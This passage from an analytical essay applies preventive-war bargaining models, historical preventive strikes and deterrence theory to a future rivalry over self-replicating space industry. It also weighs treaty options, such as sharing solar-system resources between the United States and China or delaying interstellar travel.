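If a country finds a seed on someone else's rocket and has no inspectors or suppliers who can stop the launch, it might use force. In a preventive war, one side attacks because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way.

### The promise a rising country can't make

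War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some way of dividing them that would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why governments that understand this still fight. One of his answers is that a rising country can't make a binding promise to keep treating its rival well. It would gladly make the promise to avoid a war now, but once it is stronger it can demand better terms, and no court or police force can hold it to the old ones. The rival can see this coming and may fight while it still has a good chance, even if it fears only a worse peace later and not an attack.

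A two-period example shows when this happens. Two countries divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining country would win a war now with probability *p*, or a war in the second period with probability *p*′. War costs it *c* either time, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If the declining country attacks now, it can expect

2*p* − *c*.

If it waits, the most the rising country can give it is the whole of the first period's prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rising country needs to offer only what its rival could get by fighting then, which is *p*′ − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most

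1 + *p*′ − *c*.

The cost appears in both expressions and cancels, so the declining country prefers war now if 2*p* > 1 + *p*′.

Suppose the rival's chance of winning will fall from 80% to 40%. Then 2*p* is 1.6 and 1 + *p*′ is 1.4, so it attacks. If its chance will fall from 60% to 30%, 2*p* is 1.2 and 1 + *p*′ is 1.3, so it waits. Its chance halves in both cases.

In the first case, both countries would have preferred a deal. If war costs each of them 0.1, the declining country expects 1.5 from fighting and the rising one expects 0.3, so a split of 1.6 and 0.4 would be better for both. But the declining country could get 1.6 only if its rival left it 0.6 in the second period, when the rival would need to leave it only 0.3.

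A longer future makes war more likely. If the prize lasts for *n* periods and the shift in power comes after the first, the condition becomes

*np* > 1 + (*n* − 1)*p*′.

The rising country can still hand over only the first period's prize, but its rival's weakness now affects all the later periods.

| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Periods needed for war to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
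| 80% | 40% | 2 |
| 60% | 30% | 3 |
| 60% | 50% | 6 |
| 60% | 55% | 10 |
| 10% | 5% | 20 |

War over space would seem almost certain if governments gave full weight to the billions of years the Sun will shine, but few look that far ahead. A government that values each year 5% less than the year before treats the whole future as worth about 20 years. The speed of the shift then matters a great deal, because those 20 years contain two periods if the shift takes ten years and 20 periods if it takes one.

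Very high costs also change the result, because they no longer cancel out. If a later war would cost the declining country more than it could expect to win, it can't credibly threaten one, so the rising country doesn't need to offer it anything. Attacking now must then be worth the full cost of the war, and the condition becomes 2*p* − *c* > 1. With an 80% chance of winning, the declining country attacks only if the cost is below 0.6.

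Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats the cost as a share *d* of the prize that war destroys for good. If both governments are very patient, the declining one attacks when the shift Δ in its chance of winning is large enough that

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points to cause war, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. The test applies to each period separately, so a gradual decline is safer than a sudden one. A 40-point fall spread evenly over ten periods is 4 points per period, which isn't enough to cause war if fighting would destroy even 5% of the prize.

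In a contest over space, *d* depends on what leaders care about. A nuclear war would ruin both countries, so *d* is well above half for leaders who value their cities. But it wouldn't affect the Sun's energy, so *d* would be close to zero for a leader who cared only about eventually owning the solar system.

### What governments have done

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But at the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that their fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

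American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. State Department planners argued that a few Chinese weapons would hardly change the balance of power and that an attack might only delay them. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Less than eight years later, President Nixon visited Beijing. The planners turned out to be closer to the truth than the officials who had expected an intolerable shift in power.

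Israel attacked in a similar situation on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that it feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Many people considered the raid a model success until inspectors uncovered a large secret uranium programme in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapon before the raid, and that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret programme with far more money and staff. Iraq had lost the reactor and still had no bomb ten years later, so the raid may have kept it from making plutonium while speeding up its work on uranium.

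Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. In a leaked early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the attacks had set Iran's programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. According to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors, who at the end of the year still could not verify where the uranium was. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

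In Iraq and Iran, the attackers destroyed buildings but not the knowledge or the motive, and they then knew less about what remained. A rival that attacked a space industry could have the same problem, since the leader's engineers could build another seed and hide it better.

None of these targets had nuclear weapons at the time. In 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, but it did not. A preventive attack on an American lunar factory would amount to starting a war with a stronger nuclear power to slow the growth of its industry, which no government has ever done.

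### What a rival could attack, and for how long

The targets a rival could attack change as a space industry develops. At first they are launch sites, factories and suppliers on Earth, some of them in other countries. Later they are a few spacecraft on predictable paths, and then a group of machines with no people nearby. The rival could use anything from hacking and sabotage to missiles.

An attack does the most harm while the industry still needs supplies from Earth. After that, damage only sets it back. If an attack destroys a share *s* of the machines, and the rest keep doubling in a time *T*, the industry recovers its old size after

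*T* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)).

| Share destroyed | Doublings lost | Delay if it doubles monthly | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 month | 2 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 months | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 months | 13 years |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10 months | 20 years |

A leader with 99% of all space industry would lose its whole lead if an attack destroyed 99% of its machines. But the benefit to the attacker would last only if it used the delay to build its own industry, or could attack again. If the leader's machines doubled every month, the attacker would have to repeat the attack every few months.

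A rival can attack from the time it works out what the leader is building until the leader's industry is too large or too scattered to damage badly. It might work this out decades before that industry outgrows everyone else's, or only weeks before. Metzger and colleagues' lunar factory depends on Earth for 12 years, which would give a rival plenty of time. If the factory developed eight times as fast, the rival would have only 18 months to notice, debate, prepare and strike. A more distant target would leave even less time, since a weapon can reach the Moon in days but might need a year to reach an asteroid.

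### Whether nuclear weapons would prevent the attack

In a chapter on AI and nuclear weapons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even enormous economic growth would give a country no real ability to take territory from a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. An attacker would have to destroy every weapon at once or stop every one that North Korea launched. Either operation would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand, and the defender could add decoys or use other means of delivery.

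This gives a declining country two reasons not to start a preventive war. The leader's weapons make an attack dangerous, and the declining country's own weapons make the later peace less frightening. In the two-period example, *p*′ stays higher than one would expect from comparing the two economies.

Fearon was writing about AI, and a leader with a thousand times Earth's present output could build far more interceptors than he had in mind. It would still be risking its cities on a defence that had never faced a real attack. If Fearon is right, a rival that did nothing would keep its independence but lose most of its share of space. I doubt many governments would start a nuclear war over that loss, though they might if they expected to lose their independence as well.

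Smaller attacks are harder to deter. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a limited or ambiguous attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response if it stayed below some threshold, although nobody knows in advance where that threshold is. In 2025, Ukrainian drones hit airfields deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. An attack on an unstaffed factory on the Moon would kill nobody, so a threat to destroy a city in response would be hard to believe.

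Secret sabotage looks more likely than an open attack, because a lunar factory can fail in many ordinary ways. If sabotaged software damaged the factory's motors, the leader might blame dust or bad bearings for months. Even if the leader suspected sabotage, it might not be able to prove who did it. It could retaliate against the rival's satellites, but that would put its own at risk, and it would have more of them to lose.

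### Whether the rival would believe the warning

A rival that isn't sure a breakout is coming has less reason to attack. Return to the country whose chance of winning would fall from 80% to 40%, and suppose it gives a probability *r* that the leader's machines really work. If they don't, its chance stays at 80%. Its average chance of winning later is then 0.8 − 0.4*r*, so it attacks only if

1.6 > 1.8 − 0.4*r*,

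which means *r* has to be above 50%. Early in a breakout that would take a lot of evidence, because one lunar factory that copies itself is a small thing. Companies also announce far more than they deliver. After years of hearing Elon Musk tell investors about an economy a thousand times the size of Earth's, a foreign intelligence agency might reasonably ignore the announcement that turned out to be true.

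Being open about the machines might not prevent an attack. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to win. Similarly, a space leader that shows a rival exactly how well its machines copy themselves might persuade the rival to make concessions, or might give it a design to copy and a reason to attack.

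A rival could also make the opposite mistake and start a war over a breakout that was never going to happen, particularly if its own experts had spent years warning about one. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about a technology matters more for peace than what it can do.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar situation in the race to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to stop the project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives American action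 against Iran's nuclear programme as the closest comparison.

The idea could apply to space in two ways. Rivals might sabotage the AI that would design and run the machines, in which case nobody would build a seed. Or they might let the AI race continue and threaten the space industry instead.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, using China and the United States as the example. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. He treats the claims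 as largely independent, but they may not be, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight on.

In space, a six-month delay would matter far more if industry doubled every month than if it doubled every two years.

Several critics doubt that rivals could detect a breakout in time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this objection, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says such schemes assume that outsiders can both monitor progress and interrupt it. At first, space industry is easier to monitor and contain than AI. A rocket launch is visible from orbit, unlike a better algorithm, and a refinery can't be copied in minutes like a stolen AI model. Later, space industry becomes harder to stop than AI, because an asteroid mine can spread to places that are hard to find and slow to reach, while a data centre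 stays within reach of its enemies.

A second objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat of sabotage gives the leader little reason to stop, because giving up the project is about as bad for the leader as losing it to sabotage. If sabotage has a 70% chance of working, a leader who carries on still has a 30% chance of success, while one who gives up has none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could make carrying on worse for the leader by escalating in steps, and that protecting a project against sabotage would slow it down. This answer works better for AI projects than for a space industry, which a leader could protect simply by sending the next seed somewhere else.

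A rival would also have to decide where to draw the line. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a large fleet of AI systems starts designing its own successors without human help, although they think some vagueness is useful. For space, the obvious line is full closure. In Powell's similar account of territory, small concessions normally shift power only a little, but handing over a mountain pass can shift it a lot at once, and a large enough jump causes war. But since a rival couldn't measure closure from outside, it would probably pick something it could see, such as a second factory that appeared without a delivery from Earth.

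Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is self-defence because a bid for total dominance is itself coercive. That argument is harder to apply to a company operating a legal mine. If every growing mine counted as a bid for dominance, governments would have an excuse to attack any competitor.

Researchers at RAND have proposed less aggressive alternatives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on surviving whatever its rivals' AI can do, whoever wins the race. For a country behind in space, this would mean protecting its nuclear forces, keeping its own rockets and preparing a seed that it could launch quickly.

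### Crises on Earth

An approaching breakout could turn an unrelated dispute into a war. Suppose two countries are in a crisis over territory, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory's value by fighting. Both would then prefer any settlement within a 20-point range to war. But if striking first improves a country's chance of winning by 15 points compared with striking second, only 5 points of that range are safe, because outside those 5 points one side would do better by attacking at once. Satellites are easy targets at the start of a war, so countries that depended on them more would gain more by striking first.

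The clearest danger is a war over Taiwan. If the leader's lunar factories needed Taiwanese chips, it would have more reason to defend the island, and a rival would have more reason to cut off the supply. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil to damage AI projects would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. So would attacks on launch sites, because a military already at war could add them to its list of targets without deciding to start a preventive war.

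Nuclear powers in such a crisis compete over who will accept more risk, which Fearon compares to an auction. A government might back down if it expected another chance in ten years, but it would be willing to accept more risk if it believed its position was about to become permanently worse.

Both sides might feel pressure to attack before the other breaks out. An episode described in Forethought's *ForeWord* discusses the possibility that China pulls ahead in industry on Earth while the United States leads in space. If these leads roughly offset each other, neither side has much reason to attack, but both might think they have to act soon if each government pays attention mainly to the contest it is losing.

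### Why there might be no war

Whether a rival has good reason to attack depends most on how fast space industry grows. If it doubles every two years, a worried rival would do better to build its own than to go to war. Even a limited war between nuclear powers could easily cost more than the extra 5–7% that Stone and colleagues expect a latecomer to pay. If industry doubles monthly, the rival can't catch up by building, and the case for attacking is much stronger.

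The leader can also reduce the danger by giving up some of its future strength. A promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, as Forethought's Davidson suggests, is exactly what a rising country has trouble making believable. Handing over real assets works better. In the case where a rival's chance of winning would fall from 80% to 40%, the leader could prevent an attack by transferring enough machines or launch capacity to keep that chance at 60% or above. Fearon notes that European states once did something similar with land, allowing their rivals compensating gains when they expanded. (A treaty could arrange such transfers before anyone had much to lose.)

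The leader would have to hand over the machines early, and they would have to keep working if relations broke down. A share in an American company would not reassure China much, because an American court could cancel it. A Chinese factory on the Moon with its own supply of spare parts would be more convincing.

Some rivals will be too weak to fight. In the two-period example, a country with a 50% chance of winning or less never attacks, whatever happens later. A longer future can tempt a weaker country to attack, but most countries cannot reach a factory on the Moon and would gain nothing by attacking a launch site that the leader could rebuild.

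Other rivals may prefer copying the leader's technology to attacking. Mueller thinks China might let the United States reach advanced AI first, steal what it can and then try to put the technology to better use. A country with a similar plan for space would want the first lunar factory to succeed, and would try espionage before an attack.

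## Agreeing on shares before anyone can take them

Governments might avoid many of these dangers by agreeing on how to handle space resources while nobody yet knows who will lead. They could make seizing the resources illegal, divide them in advance, or agree to put off the decision. Any such agreement has to attract the countries that expect to lead and keep them in it once they do.

### Stretching the Outer Space Treaty

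The philosopher William MacAskill proposes, in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, that governments agree on a reading of the Outer Space Treaty under which "seizers keepers" is clearly illegal. Participants in 2024 talks on space resources cited four of the treaty's articles most often, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024).

| | What it requires | What it leaves open |
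|---|---|---|
| Article I | All countries may use space and reach every area of a celestial body, and their activities must benefit all countries | How much benefit, and who decides |
| Article II | No country may appropriate space by sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means | Whether taking material or sunlight counts |
| Article VI | Governments answer for their companies, and must authorise and continually supervise them | How strict the supervision must be |
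| Article IX | Countries must respect others' interests and consult before activities that could cause harmful interference | What happens if consultation fails |

Suppose a company puts solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. It claims no territory, and Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets everyone use space, so its first square kilometre breaks no rule. A swarm that caught 90% of the Sun's light would look much more like appropriation "by means of use", but the treaty sets no threshold. A useful threshold would also have to be very low. A company taking a millionth of the sunlight would have 20 million times as much energy as humanity now uses, yet a lawyer would struggle to argue that it had appropriated the Sun. Article IX, which covers harmful interference with others' activities in space, would help even later, because a swarm that blocked 1% of everyone else's sunlight would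 need fewer than seven more doublings to surround the Sun.

Asteroids raise a different problem, because mining removes part of them. The Artemis Accords state that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", but the Stimson Center notes that China and Russia have declined to join them. Supporters of mining often compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. That comparison fails if a company uses up a whole asteroid, since nobody else can then have the free access to all its areas promised by Article I of the Outer Space Treaty.

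A United Nations working group is drafting principles on these questions. In *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, Freeland and Ahmed describe where the talks stood in July 2025. Delegations had not agreed on whether extraction amounts to appropriation. Under one optional clause, countries were to avoid destroying a celestial body, which would rule out dismantling Mercury. But a bracketed phrase in the definition of space resources excluded solar energy, so a swarm's main resource could fall outside the rules.

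*Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the group published a consolidated draft in September 2026 and planned six meetings before April 2027. The group hopes to reach consensus in 2027, but the principles will not be binding.

MacAskill's reading would have little effect unless the United States accepted it, and the United States has promoted nearly the opposite view since it passed a law on space resources in 2015. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* treats that law as a sign of a wider change in who makes space law. Telescopes and inspectors might reveal a breach, but the treaty provides no court or penalty, so other countries would have to impose sanctions or refuse to recognise the company's ownership.

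A clear prohibition would work mainly through licensing and investment. Under Article VI, a government would have to refuse to authorise an illegal mine, and investors would hesitate to fund one whose output nobody could legally own. This could stop the mining company in Stone's scenario while it was small, but not a government expanding on its own account or a company whose factories no longer needed money or parts from Earth. A government could even escape the prohibition legally by giving one year's notice of its withdrawal from the treaty.

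### Splitting the prize while the odds are even

When either of two rivals might win, both have a selfish reason to share. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. They could instead agree to share, and each would get 5,000.

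He assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they own, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This is an extreme form of diminishing returns. In mathematical terms, *r* units are worth log₁₀ *r*. A country with probability *p* of winning can then expect

*p* × log₁₀ 10,000 + (1 − *p*) × log₁₀ 1 = 4*p*,

and a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units would be worth the same to it. At even odds, that is only 100 units, or 1% of the total. Both countries would therefore much prefer 5,000 units to the gamble.

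The gain comes entirely from their dislike of risk. If they valued each unit equally, the gamble would be worth just over 5,000 units and neither would have a reason to sign. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the value of resources is the square root of their amount.

| Chance that the United States wins | Smallest share it would accept (logarithm) | Smallest share it would accept (square root) | Smallest share China would accept (logarithm) |
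|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| 80% | 16% | 64% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 40% | 81% | 0.03% |
| 95% | 63% | 90% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 91% | 98% | 0.01% |

Under Moorhouse's assumption, the United States would accept an even split unless it was more than about 92% sure of winning. If the value it placed on resources grew with their square root instead, that threshold would be about 70%.

Diminishing returns are plausible for energy, because even a thousandth of the Sun's output would meet any need a government now has. They are less plausible for power, because a government that measures itself against its rival might value the second half of the solar system as much as the first. But a government that mainly wants to avoid domination needs only a share large enough to defend itself, and would highly value a guarantee of that share.

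The countries gain less from a deal if they wait to sign it. Suppose the odds are even now, but next year one country will turn out to have a 90% chance of winning. In Moorhouse's model, the resources left over after giving each side the least it would accept fall from 98% of the total to 60%. If the countries split what is left over equally, the leader gets about 70% of everything and the other gets 30%. Signing today gives each country 50% and spares it the risk of being the one behind.

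Moorhouse shows that the same reasoning applies even when one country is ahead. The weaker side has more reason to hurry, and can offer the stronger side a larger share in return for signing now. This assumes that both agree on the odds. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, then under the square-root version each would demand 64%, and no division could satisfy both.

### Whether the winner would keep its word

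Once a country knows it has won, it would give up 5,000 units by splitting evenly and get no protection in return. This is the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war.

The dislike of risk that makes the deal attractive can also help to hold it together, provided that breaking it remains risky. Suppose a leader that breaks an even split has a probability *q* of failing and ending up with 1 unit. Under the logarithmic assumption, it breaks the deal only if

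4(1 − *q*) > log₁₀ 5,000 ≈ 3.7,

so a 7.5% chance of failure is enough to deter it. With square roots, the chance would have to be about 30%. The weaker country therefore doesn't need to match the leader, but it does need some way of making a betrayal end badly. If failure merely returned the leader to its agreed half, the leader would lose nothing by trying.

Moorhouse suggests several ways to preserve that risk. The two countries could grow in step and retaliate against small violations before those violations became decisive. They could rely on AI enforcers like the treaty bots that he and MacAskill describe, or build a jointly controlled military. He points out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. A space agreement might similarly ban the orbital interceptors that would make one side's retaliation harmless. He is more hopeful than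 not that a deal could hold, but admits that leaders may not trust untested AI enforcers when the stakes are so high.

### A bargain between the United States and China

A treaty that gave each country half of the Sun's output would look a lot like the appropriation that Article II forbids. The two countries could instead agree on limits, each promising to use no more than 40% and leaving 20% for everyone else. This would hardly change their willingness to sign. Under the logarithmic assumption, the United States would accept 40% until it was 90% sure of winning, compared with 92% for an even split.

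Including chip suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands would also make the agreement easier to enforce.

The United States and China would have to limit their growth as well as their final shares, so that neither got far ahead. The danger is greatest before both reach their ceilings. If industry doubles every year and the United States is five years ahead, its industry will be 32 times as large as China's when it reaches its ceiling. The United States would then have its strongest reason to ignore the treaty, and China would be least able to object.

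MacAskill thinks both governments might welcome such limits. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he argues that leaders who are already powerful would not want to risk an economy that doubles every six months. Each country could pledge to cap the new power generation it builds each year and check whether the other did the same. An agreement to leave space resources alone for now would lower the limit on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion.

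A cheat's lead would depend on how quickly the other side noticed and responded. If that took three months, a country that secretly resumed doubling every two years would be 9% ahead, while one that resumed doubling every month would be eight times as large as its rival. Resident inspectors who could trigger a response within a week would keep even the faster cheat's lead to about 18%, but only at sites they knew about. The agreement could therefore survive an attempted breakout if machines copied themselves slowly or if inspectors were present wherever machines could be built, but not if a hidden factory doubled every month.

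The punishment would also have to come quickly. Early on, the other country could cut off supplies, resume its own expansion or disable some of the cheat's machines. But it could only protest if it had kept no launch capacity or weapons able to reach those machines.

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests a more egalitarian plan, giving everyone alive an equal share of the solar system's resources and holding some back for future generations. Split among 8.2 billion people, each person's share of the Sun's output would be about 2,400 times the energy all of humanity uses today. Americans would hold about 4% of the total and Chinese citizens about 17%. Under the logarithmic assumption, the United States would prefer its guaranteed 4% to a gamble until its chance of winning reached about 66%. If value instead grew with the square root of resources, it would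 reject the plan once its chance passed 20%. The plan therefore depends much more on Moorhouse's assumption than an even split does.

### Putting the decision off

Governments that can't agree on shares might still agree to delay interstellar travel. MacAskill would have any new space law or treaty allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks few people would object, since nobody is planning such a trip. Forethought's list includes a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern across such distances, or until a fixed date such as 2100.

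Waiting until 2100 would use only about one part in 70 million of the Sun's remaining life. But every country capable of sending a probe would have to sign an agreement to wait, because one launch could found a settlement that nobody could call back. A launch might be visible if it used powerful lasers. Checking a probe described as scientific would be harder, since a small replicator could travel among its instruments.

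The other countries could punish a breach by sending faster probes. If a cheat launched a probe at 10% of light speed and a rival sent one ten years later at 50%, the rival's probe would overtake after 1.25 light years, long before either reached the nearest star. This threat would work against a small group with a slow rocket, but not against the owner of a large swarm, whose probes nobody could catch. A ban on leaving the solar system therefore needs limits on industry within it.

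MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless their members renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964 and began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, which took effect in 1973. He says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join an American-led project. The permanent terms were also better for those countries, because they capped any member's vote at 40%, whereas Comsat, the American member, had begun with 61%.

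Intelsat is an encouraging example of a leader giving up control, but the United States needed its partners. An international telephone call requires a ground station at each end, so a network that nobody else joined would have been nearly useless. A country with self-replicating industry in space might need nothing from the other members by the time they met to renegotiate. Moorhouse raises this problem with any temporary deal, since the new terms will reflect any shift in power, and both sides may race for a stronger position before the old terms expire.

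The nine years between Intelsat's agreements would also be far too long if machines were multiplying quickly. Even an industry that doubled only once a year would grow 512-fold in that time.

MacAskill suggests measuring the term by events instead of years. For example, restrictions could begin once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. This is a poor trigger because the figure is already about 0.6%. Growth in satellite internet subscriptions could push it past 1%, while a small factory that copied itself would barely change it. A better trigger would be the first factory to build a working copy of itself, or a fixed amount of power generated beyond Earth orbit.

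An agreement with a review date is easier to sign than a permanent one. Moorhouse notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. 80,000 Hours is more doubtful about delay in general, because delay can require more cooperation than companies and governments will accept. It sees more promise in deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes.

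### Signing before anyone understands the terms

An early bargain could lock in mistakes for a very long time. Moorhouse points to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. People given a share of the solar system might also sell too soon for too little. He suggests limiting how much of their claim people can trade away, perhaps to 10%, and letting a later tribunal cancel deals that were clearly foolish at the time.

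Advanced AI might also negotiate a better agreement than diplomats can today. In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Moorhouse's summary of his own argument, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests writing down only general principles and trusting wiser people or AI systems to work out the details fairly. This would avoid many early errors, but a vague promise would be easiest to reinterpret once one side had won. Governments could reduce that danger by fixing minimum shares now and setting the rules for their use later.

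Other readers question whether splitting space is the right aim. One worries that two rival powers spreading through the galaxy would threaten and fight each other, and would rather they jointly built one superintelligence that gave weight to the values of both. Another, Michael Dickens, argues that if the two countries can cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. A joint AI would remove the need to police two separate expansions, but a flaw in it would affect everyone. Dickens's proposal would also postpone the contest for space if self-replicating industry requires superintelligence.

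Powerful countries may ignore the agreements they sign. *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the institutions created during the Cold War to govern space no longer work. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) describes declining international acceptance of the idea that space is a commons. That decline makes a generous reading of Article I harder to defend.

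An unreliable agreement can still be worth signing. In Moorhouse's example, an even split is worth 3.7 and an even gamble is worth 2. If a broken deal returned both countries to the gamble, any chance of the deal holding would make it worth signing. But an honest country might slow down while the other cheats. Suppose this would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 20%, which is worth 0.8. It should then sign only if the deal has at least a 41% chance of holding, or about 60% if value grows with the square root of a country's share. A country could accept a much lower chance if the treaty let it keep its own rockets and a seed ready to launch.
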